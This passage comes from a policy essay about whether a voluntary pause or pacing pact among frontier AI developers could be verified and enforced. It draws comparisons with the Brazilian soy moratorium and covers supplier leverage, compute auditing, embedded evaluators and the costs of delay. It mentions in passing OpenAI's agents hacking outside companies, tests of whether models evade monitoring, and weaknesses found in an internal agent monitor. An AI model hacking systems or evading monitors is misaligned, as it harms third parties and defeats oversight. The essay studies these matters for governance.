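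Only the firms further up the chain could reach all five. TSMC and the three memory makers supply almost everyone, including Google. But chips take months to manufacture, so a refusal by TSMC would take months to reduce supply, and a refusal by ASML could take years. These firms are also several steps removed from the developers who train the models. A machine that ASML sells to TSMC may print chips for phones one month and for AI the next. ASML could not single out a frontier developer unless TSMC passed the condition on to Nvidia, Nvidia passed it to the cloud companies, and each of them enforced it.

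Anthropic is becoming less dependent on the cloud companies. Under a plan it calls Anthropic Direct, it has begun signing leases for data centres that partners will build and manage, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years. Forlini reports that Anthropic wants to depend less on suppliers that are also its competitors. The new landlords could still refuse service, but a campaign would have to persuade them too, and few people will have heard of them.

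### Campaigns against suppliers so far

Campaigners have had the most success with data centres, the part of the supply chain that people live next to. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition in the United States, counted $64 billion of projects that opponents had helped block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre complex, reportedly intended for Amazon, after residents objected to the water and electricity it would use. The developer then tried to build it outside the city limits. That December more than 230 environmental groups, including Greenpeace, asked Congress for a national moratorium on new data centres.

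"No new data centres" is at least as clear as Greenpeace's demand on soy, and the campaign has allies with no interest in AI safety. But most local opponents worry about electricity bills, water and noise. A developer could satisfy them by paying for its own power station and then train as much as before. Blocking a site also doesn't affect chips already installed elsewhere. $64 billion is less than Nvidia's data centre business earned in a single quarter of 2026.

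Lenders are another possible target, since companies borrow heavily to build data centres. By the end of 2020, campaigners had persuaded the six largest American banks to rule out financing oil drilling in the Arctic. The banks gave up little business, because few oil companies wanted to drill there. AI lending, by contrast, is growing, and banks are competing for it. No large bank seems to have required a borrower to limit training as a condition of a loan.

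Cloud companies have occasionally cut off customers on ethical grounds. In January 2021, days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with Trump supporters, because Parler had failed to remove posts that encouraged violence. Parler went offline at once and sued. A judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service, but Parler was back online with another host within weeks.

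In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some storage and AI services from an Israeli military unit. The Guardian had reported that the unit was using them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, and Microsoft employees had been protesting against the company's military contracts for more than a year. According to the Guardian, the unit planned to move the data to Amazon.

Both cases show that a cloud company can act within days or weeks when publicity is bad enough. Like the staff who opposed face recognition at Amazon, Microsoft's protesters already had a demand when the news broke. But both customers were small, both had apparently broken existing rules, and other providers were available. Each decision cost the cloud company far less than losing a frontier developer would.

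Chip companies have less of a record. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast some new graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency, to keep them available for gamers. It soon accidentally released software that removed one of the limits, and miners later found ways around the rest. The restriction still showed that a chip company can discourage a use it dislikes, although Nvidia's reasons were commercial. No chip or cloud company appears to have refused to supply a frontier developer because the developer's models were becoming too capable.

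Suppliers might accept a narrower rule to protect themselves. The companies that OpenAI's agents hacked in July include Modal Labs, which rents out computing power, and Hugging Face, which Nvidia has since agreed to buy. A contract that let a cloud company suspend an AI developer's training after such a breach would also protect the cloud company's other customers. A campaign could press for such contracts after the next incident.

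A full supplier pact looks more plausible if the developers agree to pause first. Suppliers would then refuse one defector while still selling to everyone else, and the developers that kept the agreement would want them to. Without an agreement among developers, a campaign would be asking suppliers to force a pause on some of their most valuable customers and, in Google's case, on its own laboratory.

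## Could outsiders tell whether a developer had broken the pact?

A cloud or chip company could punish a developer for breaking a pause only if someone found out. The soy traders solved this problem easily, because anyone with satellite images can see a cleared field. Most of the evidence that an AI developer had kept training would be on its own computers, which outsiders can inspect only with the developer's permission.

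### How the soy traders caught farmers

Brazil's space agency publishes a yearly map of forest loss in the Amazon. Analysts working for the traders and environmental groups used it to find every patch larger than 25 hectares (about 35 football pitches) that had lost its forest after the cutoff date. They then checked later satellite images of those patches for soy, which turns green and dries out on a different schedule from pasture. They left out municipalities with little soy, but the area they monitored contained about 98 percent of the Amazon's soy in the 2018/19 season.

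The analysts could then identify the farm by laying the patch over the map from a public registry, where landowners must submit their property boundaries. The working group put the farm on a blacklist that all the member traders could consult, and published a yearly report on how much soy was grown in breach of the rule. In 2018/19, that was less than 2 percent of the soy area.

The system missed clearings under 25 hectares, and it relied on registry boundaries that owners draw themselves and states are slow to check, as Rausch and Gibbs note. But it was cheap, since the government had already paid for the map and the registry, and farmers found its results hard to dispute. If a farmer insisted that a field was already bare in July 2008, an image from August 2008 showing trees there would disprove the claim, and Greenpeace or a rival trader could look at the same image. The field would also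 still be there a year later, so analysts could catch a violation they had missed the season before.

A training run leaves no such mark on the landscape. When it ends, the developer uses the chips for other work, and the result is a file that it can copy, hide or delete. Even the date can be unclear, because a developer can keep pretraining an old model instead of starting a new one. In a LessWrong reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic are both probably doing this. A developer accused of training a new model after the cutoff date could say that it had only improved an old one.

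### What a satellite can see

Outsiders can at least find data centres by satellite. Epoch AI tracks large AI data centres using satellite images, building permits and company announcements, and pays particular attention to cooling equipment. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the fans and chillers outside a data centre show roughly how much power it can use and how many chips it can hold. New substations and gas turbines give similar clues. A campaign could use this method to check a promise to build no new data centres, because new construction would be about as visible as newly cleared forest.

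A pause in training would be harder to check, because overhead images can't show whether chips are training a new model or serving customers. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, starts to apply at training runs of 10^26 operations. At a realistic rate of 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, 100,000 H100s would finish a run of that size in about a month. At the end of 2025, OpenAI could have done the run on about 6 percent of its chips while the rest worked as usual, and the buildings would have looked the same from above.

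Measurements of power and network traffic would reveal more. In pretraining, thousands of chips calculate together, stop to exchange results and start again, so their power use rises and falls in step and a lot of data passes between them. Serving customers is different because requests arrive at all hours and small groups of chips can answer them independently. A cloud company could probably notice the difference with its own equipment. But data centre operators already smooth out swings in power to protect the grid, and a developer breaking the pact could mix in other work to blur the pattern.

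Reinforcement learning is even harder to spot. The model spends much of its time writing answers for a program to score, which looks a lot like serving customers.

### Methods that exist and methods that don't

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, and that developers keep a record of each training run. An inspector could later retrieve some of the snapshots, compare them with the record and repeat parts of the run to check that the record was genuine. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

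Under this scheme an inspector would need to check only a sample of chips. If a secret run had used one in every hundred of a developer's chips, an inspector who picked 300 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of those used. But the chips would have to save the snapshots in a way that their owner couldn't tamper with, and no chip on sale appears to do that.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, described six largely independent ways for governments to check on one another. Some relied on security features inside the chips, some on monitoring devices attached to them, and the rest on people, including whistleblowers. A government that evaded one method might still be caught by another. But many of the technologies did not exist yet or had not faced a determined attempt to fool them.

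The draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would not depend on better chips. It would give inspectors continuing physical access to data centres and forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. It would also ban training runs above 10^24 operations. At the rate assumed above, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach that limit, so the chip rule would help enforce the training rule. To find hidden chips, governments would use sales records, electricity data, intelligence agencies and surprise inspections.

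A voluntary pact has no police or spies, but it needs them less because its members would be a few well-known companies that had agreed to inspection. The inspectors' main worry would be extra compute that a member rented elsewhere. A registry of chips would help, as would location checks, in which a trusted server sends a chip a signal and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software of this kind. The software can show where a chip is but not what it is doing.

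Larsen and Dean have the most detailed plan for finding out what the chips are doing. A developer would log every job on its chips, including which person or AI agent started it, which chips it used, for how long, and with what code and data. Software and staff would sort the jobs into categories such as serving customers and capabilities research. The developer would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not counted as capabilities research. An outside auditor would check the figures. If the developer described one of the 30 projects as work on a safety filter, for example, the auditor could open the code and see whether it actually trained a better model.

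Larsen and Dean admit that a company could cheat the basic version by mislabelling jobs or running them on someone else's chips. They think additional auditing could reduce the error to about 6 percent, even under heavy pressure to cheat, but no developer appears to have tried the full scheme. They also want companies to include the figures in financial filings, where a false number can have legal consequences. The chief executive and board would then have good reason to check the numbers themselves.

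Whistleblowers could reveal a breach without any new technology. A large training run involves many people, and the July letter suggests that quite a few of them would welcome a slower pace. SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks or breaches of that law, but breaking a private pact might not count as either. As AI does more of the research, fewer people may see enough of it to notice a breach.

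| Method | What it could show | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and permits | Where data centres are and roughly how much power they can use | In use |
| Chip registries and location checks | Who has how many chips, and where | Sales records and some location software, but no complete registry |
| Power and network measurements | Whether many chips are training together | Instruments exist, but not a proven way to defeat disguise |
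| Audited compute logs | How much compute goes to each kind of work | Detailed plans, little outside testing |
| Snapshots saved by chips | What a particular training run did | Needs development |
| Whistleblowers | Deliberate breaches that staff know about | Available, with partial legal protection |
| Embedded evaluators | Almost anything the company agrees to show | Early trials |

### Why the rule is hard to write

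Inspectors also need a rule to apply. The simplest is a limit on the number of operations in a training run, as PauseAI has proposed. But according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of the models below that figure had advanced the frontier.

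Anthropic said it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOPs, much less than outsiders had generally guessed. A pact with that limit would have allowed most of what the company released that year. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of the recent gains came from better algorithms, not only from more compute. He also said that relying on this threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside the scope of regulation, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports.

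A pact could set the limit lower. Anthropic has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10^25 operations since June, and the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 is about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. But a lower limit affects more developers and requires inspectors to watch smaller groups of chips. It also goes out of date, because better methods let developers train more capable models with the same compute. If the compute needed for a given model fell threefold each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years. The limit also would not restrain everyone equally. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, which would let it build a stronger model under the same limit.

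On LessWrong, backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring compute, since clusters too small for anyone to monitor might soon be dangerous. Nesov was less worried because Anthropic had said only "most" models, so its strongest ones could have used more compute. Nesov guessed that one of them, Fable 5, might have taken about 3 × 10^26 operations. So inspectors might still be able to detect the models that matter most, at least for now.

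Another option is to limit how good the model gets instead of how much compute goes into it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) suggests using perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of a text it hasn't seen before. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments, and a lower score is better. Pachocki wants developers to agree not to go below a certain level until they reach a safety milestone, such as a better way to monitor a model's reasoning. Unlike a compute limit, a perplexity limit would not loosen as algorithms improved.

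OpenAI published its own figures with the proposal, and outsiders soon used them. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

Kaplan (2026) pointed out in reply, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026) describes Kaplan's main example in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had almost exactly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. A third, GPT-4.5, had a lower loss than either but scored only 137. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

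Such a limit would also encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, a drawback that *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) draws from Anthropic's reply. OpenAI and Anthropic both suspect that this stage of training caused the summer's incidents, so the pact could push developers towards the riskier way of making progress.

Companies' perplexity scores are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into more fragments per word than OpenAI's do. This lowers their perplexity per fragment, so Anthropic would seem closer to the limit than it was. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an independent body could fix this fairly easily with a shared set of test data.

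Larsen and colleagues worry more about cheating. A model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to any word containing a Z. Anyone would notice that trick, but auditors would have to read the training code and data to catch subtler ones. Developers could also keep discovering better methods without using them, then catch up quickly once the limit was lifted or broken. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal as a first standard that developers could improve later.

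Kaplan would use several measures at once, including a capability score taken after reinforcement learning, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but the results are more open to argument than a picture of a field. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. And a developer can't be certain of a model's final score until it has trained the model, which may be too late.

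### METR inside Anthropic

Kaplan and Amodei both want outsiders to work inside the companies and check such figures. Amodei calls embedded evaluators "the key step" for making any promise about pacing verifiable, and has committed Anthropic to admitting them. The evaluators would have much the same access as employees. They would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. The comparison is a little generous to Anthropic, because bank supervisors have legal powers, while an AI company can ask its evaluators to leave.

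METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, has run the most informative trial of this kind of access so far. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on computing, staffing, test scores and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but did provide free use of its models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance to, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

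Through this access, METR learned things that no satellite image or public test could have shown. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its research, though by less than double. Anthropic was less confident about this in the unpublished version of its report, and METR calculated from one of the indicators there that the speed-up was 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

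METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. If a pact had limited each developer to 1.5 times its old rate, METR could not have said with confidence whether Anthropic was breaking it, even after eleven weeks inside the company. But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, which suggests that it could see the compute records fairly well. An evaluator with that access might be able to tell whether a large training run was under way, which is simpler than measuring how fast a company is improving.

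The public saw much less than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, and METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

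Still, these terms were better than the earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but didn't, and it redacted nothing. By November, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered.

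As Anthropic's reason for the redactions suggests, evidence of how a developer is improving its models may well help a rival improve its own. The soy traders never had this problem, because a photograph of a soy field doesn't teach a rival how to grow soy. Competition law may also restrict what the companies can show one another. They could get round this by having the same evaluators work inside every member company and announce only whether each had kept the pact. Rivals would then have to trust the evaluators' word, whereas anyone who doubted the soy blacklist could check the images.

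That places a lot of trust in a small organisation. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises evaluators from several organisations, which would help, but the company would still choose its own inspectors.

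METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. This may be the most worrying detail for a pact, because a cap on capabilities research would depend on that split. Anthropic publishes its own snapshot of how it allocates compute, but rivals would want someone else to confirm it.

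OpenAI has also given outsiders access. Bot Mutiny reports that during a three-week exercise, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, found weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR had not verified that.

### Which restraint is easiest to check

A hold on releases would be the easiest of the four demands to check, because new models go on sale in public. If a developer passed off a new model as an update to an old one, outsiders could test it and notice a sudden improvement. They would find it much harder to tell whether the developer had secretly given a new model to a few partners.

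A halt to large training runs would be the next easiest to check, provided developers gave outsiders access. When OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in the summer, the public mostly had to take their word for it. An embedded evaluator with access to compute records could have confirmed much of what they said, and a cloud company could have supplied supporting evidence. A pause in pretraining would be easier to check than a pause in reinforcement learning, so Anthropic's delay to its next pretraining run is a better model for a pact than OpenAI's two-week pause.

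Pacing through a cap on compute would be harder to check, because someone would have to classify all of a company's work before anyone could say whether it had exceeded the cap. Even the best version of Larsen and Dean's audit would leave room to cheat. If the 6 percent error refers to the company's total compute, a developer with a 15 percent cap could be using 21 percent. That would be a serious breach, though the developer would still be using far less than the 64 percent in their example of a company under no cap.

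A halt to all capabilities research would be the hardest to check. The same 6 percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 would be about 100,000 H100s, enough for the month-long run described above, even though the pact would allow no such run. Some safety research also makes models more capable as a side effect. Employees would be an inspector's best source here, because anyone who saw a colleague training a better model would know that the company was breaking the pact. They couldn't tell that under a 15 percent cap, because the experiment might be within the limit.

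## What would holding back cost?

Members have less reason to cheat on a pact that costs them little. The soy pact cost farmers little because they had plenty of other land to plant. An AI developer that stopped training would also have other uses for its chips and staff, so a pause of a few weeks might cost it little. A pause long enough to make much difference to safety would cost far more.

### Soy farmers had land to spare

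By the 2008 cutoff, farmers and ranchers had cleared 9.7 to 15 million hectares that soy could spread onto. Rausch and colleagues report that the Amazon's soy area more than tripled under the pact, with hardly any direct clearing of forest.

Even then, owners of farms that already grew soy could have planted another 1.7 million hectares without clearing forest, which would have added nearly 20 percent to the 2024 crop. The pact discouraged them from legally clearing forest, but the law left them only about 60,000 hectares to clear, or about one hectare for every 28 hectares of open land they could have planted.

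The pact does not seem to have lowered prices either. Rausch and colleagues compared soy markets under the pact with nearby areas outside it and found no consistent difference in the prices farmers received. Farmers with blocked soy had to sell it cheaply, however, and such individual losses can be missed in an average. An independent check on the prices would be welcome, because WWF-Switzerland funded the research and its Brazilian sister organisation has been defending the pact in court.

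Compliance was also cheap for the traders, because they shared one monitoring system and none had to build its own to trace soy back to farms. Rausch and colleagues expect costs to rise if each company now makes its own promise, as the palm oil traders did.

Most of the cost fell on people who owned land but did not yet grow soy. The pact put about 739,000 hectares of suitable land off limits to soy even though the owners had cleared it legally after 2008, and most of this land was on properties without any soy. Private landowners in the Amazon could also still legally clear 9.1 million hectares of forest suitable for soy. The pact made that forest worth less to anyone hoping to clear it and sell the land to a soy farmer.

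Producers' groups complained that the pact punished people for doing what Brazilian law allowed. They were right, although most clearing after 2008 was illegal. Rausch and colleagues suspect that much of the opposition came from people who stood to profit from expanding the agricultural frontier, since established soy farmers were losing so little.

### A six-week launch delay in dollars

In AI, the most obvious cost of restraint is delayed or lost revenue. Suppose Anthropic had a new model ready on 1 October 2026 but waited six weeks to launch it. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's revenue was $17.0 billion that quarter, 47 percent more than in the second. If revenue kept growing at that rate, it would reach $24.9 billion in the fourth quarter. Weekly revenue would start at about $1.6 billion and rise by about 3 percent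 each week.

If all this growth depends on the new model, sales stay flat until it launches, and by mid-November Anthropic has lost about $0.9 billion in sales. If customers then adopt the new model at once, sales jump to where they would have been anyway and the losses stop. But if growth only restarts from the lower level, Anthropic stays six weeks behind, and it has lost $3.2 billion in sales by the end of December, with further losses in 2027.

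The assumption is probably too harsh, because some growth comes from customers finding more uses for models they already have. The table shows what happens if only half of the growth depends on the new model.

| Growth that depends on the new model | Loss by 31 December if sales catch up at launch | Loss by 31 December if sales stay behind |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | $0.9 billion | $3.2 billion |
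| Half of it | $0.5 billion | $1.7 billion |

The delay would therefore cost between 2 and 13 percent of the quarter's revenue. The low end is about what Anthropic already gives up through price cuts and discounts, which took roughly $600 million off its revenue growth between the second and third quarters. The high end is more than its third-quarter adjusted operating profit of about $2.5 billion, which excludes stock-based pay and some charitable charges. Growth had already slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter, and all four figures would be smaller if it slowed further.

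Whether sales catch up depends largely on what rivals release. Anthropic's customers move to new models quickly, which suggests many would adopt a delayed one as soon as they could. But if OpenAI launched something better during the six weeks, some would already have left. In a coordinated pause, rivals would be waiting too, so the smaller losses are more likely.

Anthropic's third quarter gives some idea of what falling behind costs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slower growth partly to a rough patch in which users disliked several of Anthropic's models and OpenAI's Astra impressed people. It still grew by 47 percent, so a few weaker months did not ruin it. (Mowshowitz also mentions claims that demand dips in that season.)

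### What to do with the chips and the staff

Chips cost money whether or not they are training anything. Anthropic spent an average of about $2.2 billion every six weeks on compute for research and future models in the first half of 2026. A developer that left all that compute idle would waste a lot of money, but it would have little reason to do so, because its customers and other projects also need chips.

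The closest thing AI companies have to old pasture is the compute that a pause in training would free. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic has been so short of compute that it bought $5.0 billion of it under short-term contracts in the third quarter, at much higher prices than it pays under long-term ones. If Anthropic stopped a training run, it could use the chips to serve customers and let some of the short-term contracts lapse. The savings could offset part of the lost revenue for a while.

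There also seems to be room to sell existing models more widely. In the year to the end of September, more than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic, but only about 250 of them spent more than $10 million. Customers it already had a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much (a net revenue retention of about 900 percent). But they also got better models during that year, so it's unclear how much more they would have spent on the old ones.

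An old model loses value when a rival releases a better one, unlike old pasture, which stays just as fertile when a neighbour clears some forest. The untapped uses of existing models are therefore worth much more to a developer if everyone pauses. Even then, they may not last as long as the soy farmers' spare land did, because customers would eventually find most of them.

A company can also reassign staff. Amodei said in November that Anthropic had recently moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. They include several senior leaders from the teams that build its models, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The company loses whatever those people would otherwise have built, a loss that does not appear in any accounts. Some of them may also prefer building models and leave for a company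 that lets them.

A company can also lose staff by carrying on at full speed. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters. One speaker, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from the company over safety.

### Contracts and investors

Anthropic's long-term contracts would make a long pause much harder than a short one. The company has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, including leases, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that this total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected payments. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available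 credit at the end of September, so it could easily survive six weeks of flat sales, but it could not keep paying for these commitments indefinitely unless its revenue grew.

Soy farmers had made no comparable bet on clearing more forest. Anthropic is also betting partly on the activity that many campaigners most want to stop. In Mowshowitz's reading of the company's share filing, its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company warns that it will lose to rivals if that plan fails.

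Investors have been surprisingly relaxed about short delays. Anthropic's shares rose on news of the November delay, though a week earlier they had dipped below the $83 at which the company first sold them, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Nolan mentions rumours that weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to break encryption, which may have excited some buyers more than the delay did. A rise on news of a six-week delay is also weak evidence of how investors would react to a year-long one.

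### People waiting for better AI

A pause in AI would delay whatever benefits the next models would have brought. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he feels the urgency personally because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

A short delay to one training run hardly affects these hopes. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that all of Anthropic's current models stay on sale. But if Amodei is right about the cures, a year's pause in all development could delay some of them by up to a year, and people would die in the meantime. For anyone who shares his optimism, that delay may matter more than all the lost revenue, and it would harm patients who had no say in the pact.

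### What Anthropic's delay bought

Anthropic delayed the run to better secure the new model's weights (its parameters) and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. There is a good argument for doing the security work first, because a company cannot recall a stolen model. If 100 people spent the six weeks on this work, that would equal about 12 years of work by one person. It is hard to say how much of it the delay made possible, because Anthropic could have moved the same people without delaying the run.

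The delay may not have set Anthropic back much either. The commenter Archimedes, replying to StanislavKrym, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic had released two new models on 9 November, but nobody outside the company can confirm it.

The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because smaller experiments continue during the delay, so a training run that starts in January can use methods that nobody had in November.

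Amodei's account suggests that the delay gained more time. He said that smaller-scale research would make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay, whereas a gain of two or three days out of 42 would mean making up more than 90 percent of it. The two accounts may not be comparable, since Amodei was probably thinking of when the next model would be ready, and the AI Futures Project was estimating when AI would become dangerous. Its estimate also comes from a simulation that nobody can test against a real delay. But even if the estimate is too low by a factor of five, the delay gained about two weeks at most.

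If the eventual launch slips by the full six weeks, Anthropic will have given up roughly $0.5 billion to $3.2 billion, as in the worked example. That would be a poor bargain if the only aim were to postpone dangerous AI, but it could be worthwhile as a way to get the security right before training a more capable model. If dangerous capabilities arrive only two or three days later, as estimated, cures that depend on the same progress should not be delayed by much more.

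### Getting more delay for less money

Anthropic's other promise that day may slow progress more while requiring less sacrifice. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that requires a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if companies kept to it as AI took over the research, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A 60- to 90-day wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate similar delays for superintelligence, 37 days from a 14-day wait and 126 from a 60-day one. They used the AI Futures Project's model,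 so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

A waiting period slows progress more than delaying a single training run because it applies to every new model. It also limits the use of AI to improve AI, which these forecasters expect to drive most of the acceleration. Anthropic could sell the model to customers during the wait, so it need not lose any revenue at first. A waiting period is therefore one of the cheaper things a campaign could ask for, although it would be harder to check than a halt to large training runs.

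Critics consider 14 days almost worthless. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had already compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says that slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once AI starts improving itself in earnest, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks.

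### Would a longer pause be worth it?

The argument for a longer pause is that making very capable AI safe will take much longer than companies are giving themselves. Lifland does not think anyone is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI. He believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Amodei is more hopeful, but wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The forecasters estimate that nothing Anthropic has done so far has gained close to that much time.

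There may also be little time left to start. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, expects superintelligence around early 2028 unless something slows development. If the leading company has not solved alignment by then, avoiding catastrophe could require a pause or very aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months of November 2026. Jurkovic recommends pressuring the AI companies directly, because persuading them to act without the government is one of the few approaches that could work that quickly.

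The spring and summer slowdowns offer some evidence that developers can use extra time well. Without its April freeze, for example, Anthropic might have kept training on faulty tasks. But finding faults in today's models is far from knowing how to control a superintelligent one. Extra time is also useful only if companies use it, and Steven Adler told Fortune in September that serious preventative controls "still seem to be missing", even after the summer's pauses.

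One objection is that safety researchers need better AI to make faster progress. AI companies plan to have their models do much of the safety research, so a pause would delay those research tools as well as the danger. Lifland calls those plans "nebulous", which seems fair. Researchers could also still do a lot with existing models, and if a pause freed up compute, they could run more of them.

A pause could also leave developers with a large stock of unused chips. Much of the hardware in Anthropic's contracts has yet to be delivered. If it kept arriving during a pause, developers could train far larger models as soon as the pause ended, and some of the time gained would be lost. A pact could reduce this problem by limiting how fast members sped up again, but companies would then have to leave expensive equipment underused for even longer.

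The more sweeping objection is that AI development might not restart after a pause. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that recent progress depends on a surge of investment and that investors are easily frightened. On this view, "a pause probably equals an AI winter", a long slump in funding and progress, and humanity might never build superintelligence, which wolajacy considers worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

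Investors would probably leave if a pause lasted years, because so much of the spending relies on future growth. Whether that counts against a pause depends on what one wants from it. Lifland wants development to slow for many years, which an AI winter would achieve. Losing investors would be a much stronger objection for Amodei, who wants the cures and thinks careful companies can build AI safely. It would also matter to the companies a campaign needs to persuade, because an AI winter could bankrupt them.

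## What happens if some developers do not join?

Some developers would almost certainly stay out of an AI pact and use the time to catch up. The commodity pacts never covered everyone either, and outsiders made them less effective. In AI the damage could be much greater, because a single developer that kept going might build what the others had paused to avoid building.

### Where the clearing went

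The main worry about the soy pact was leakage, meaning that farmers might clear land in the Cerrado instead of the Amazon. Heilmayr and colleagues found no sign that the pact had increased soy deforestation in the Cerrado. But *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation in Brazil* (Villoria, Garrett and colleagues, 2022) used an economic model to estimate that extra clearing elsewhere in Brazil offsets 43 to 50 percent of the forest that zero-deforestation policies for soy save.

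The two results conflict less than they seem to. Heilmayr and colleagues used satellite records, but so many things affected clearing in the Cerrado that they could have missed a moderate amount of leakage. The estimate by Villoria and colleagues depends on their model's assumptions. If that estimate is right, the pact's measured benefit is also in doubt, because Heilmayr and colleagues compared the Amazon with the Cerrado, and any clearing the pact pushed into the Cerrado would make the Amazon look better.

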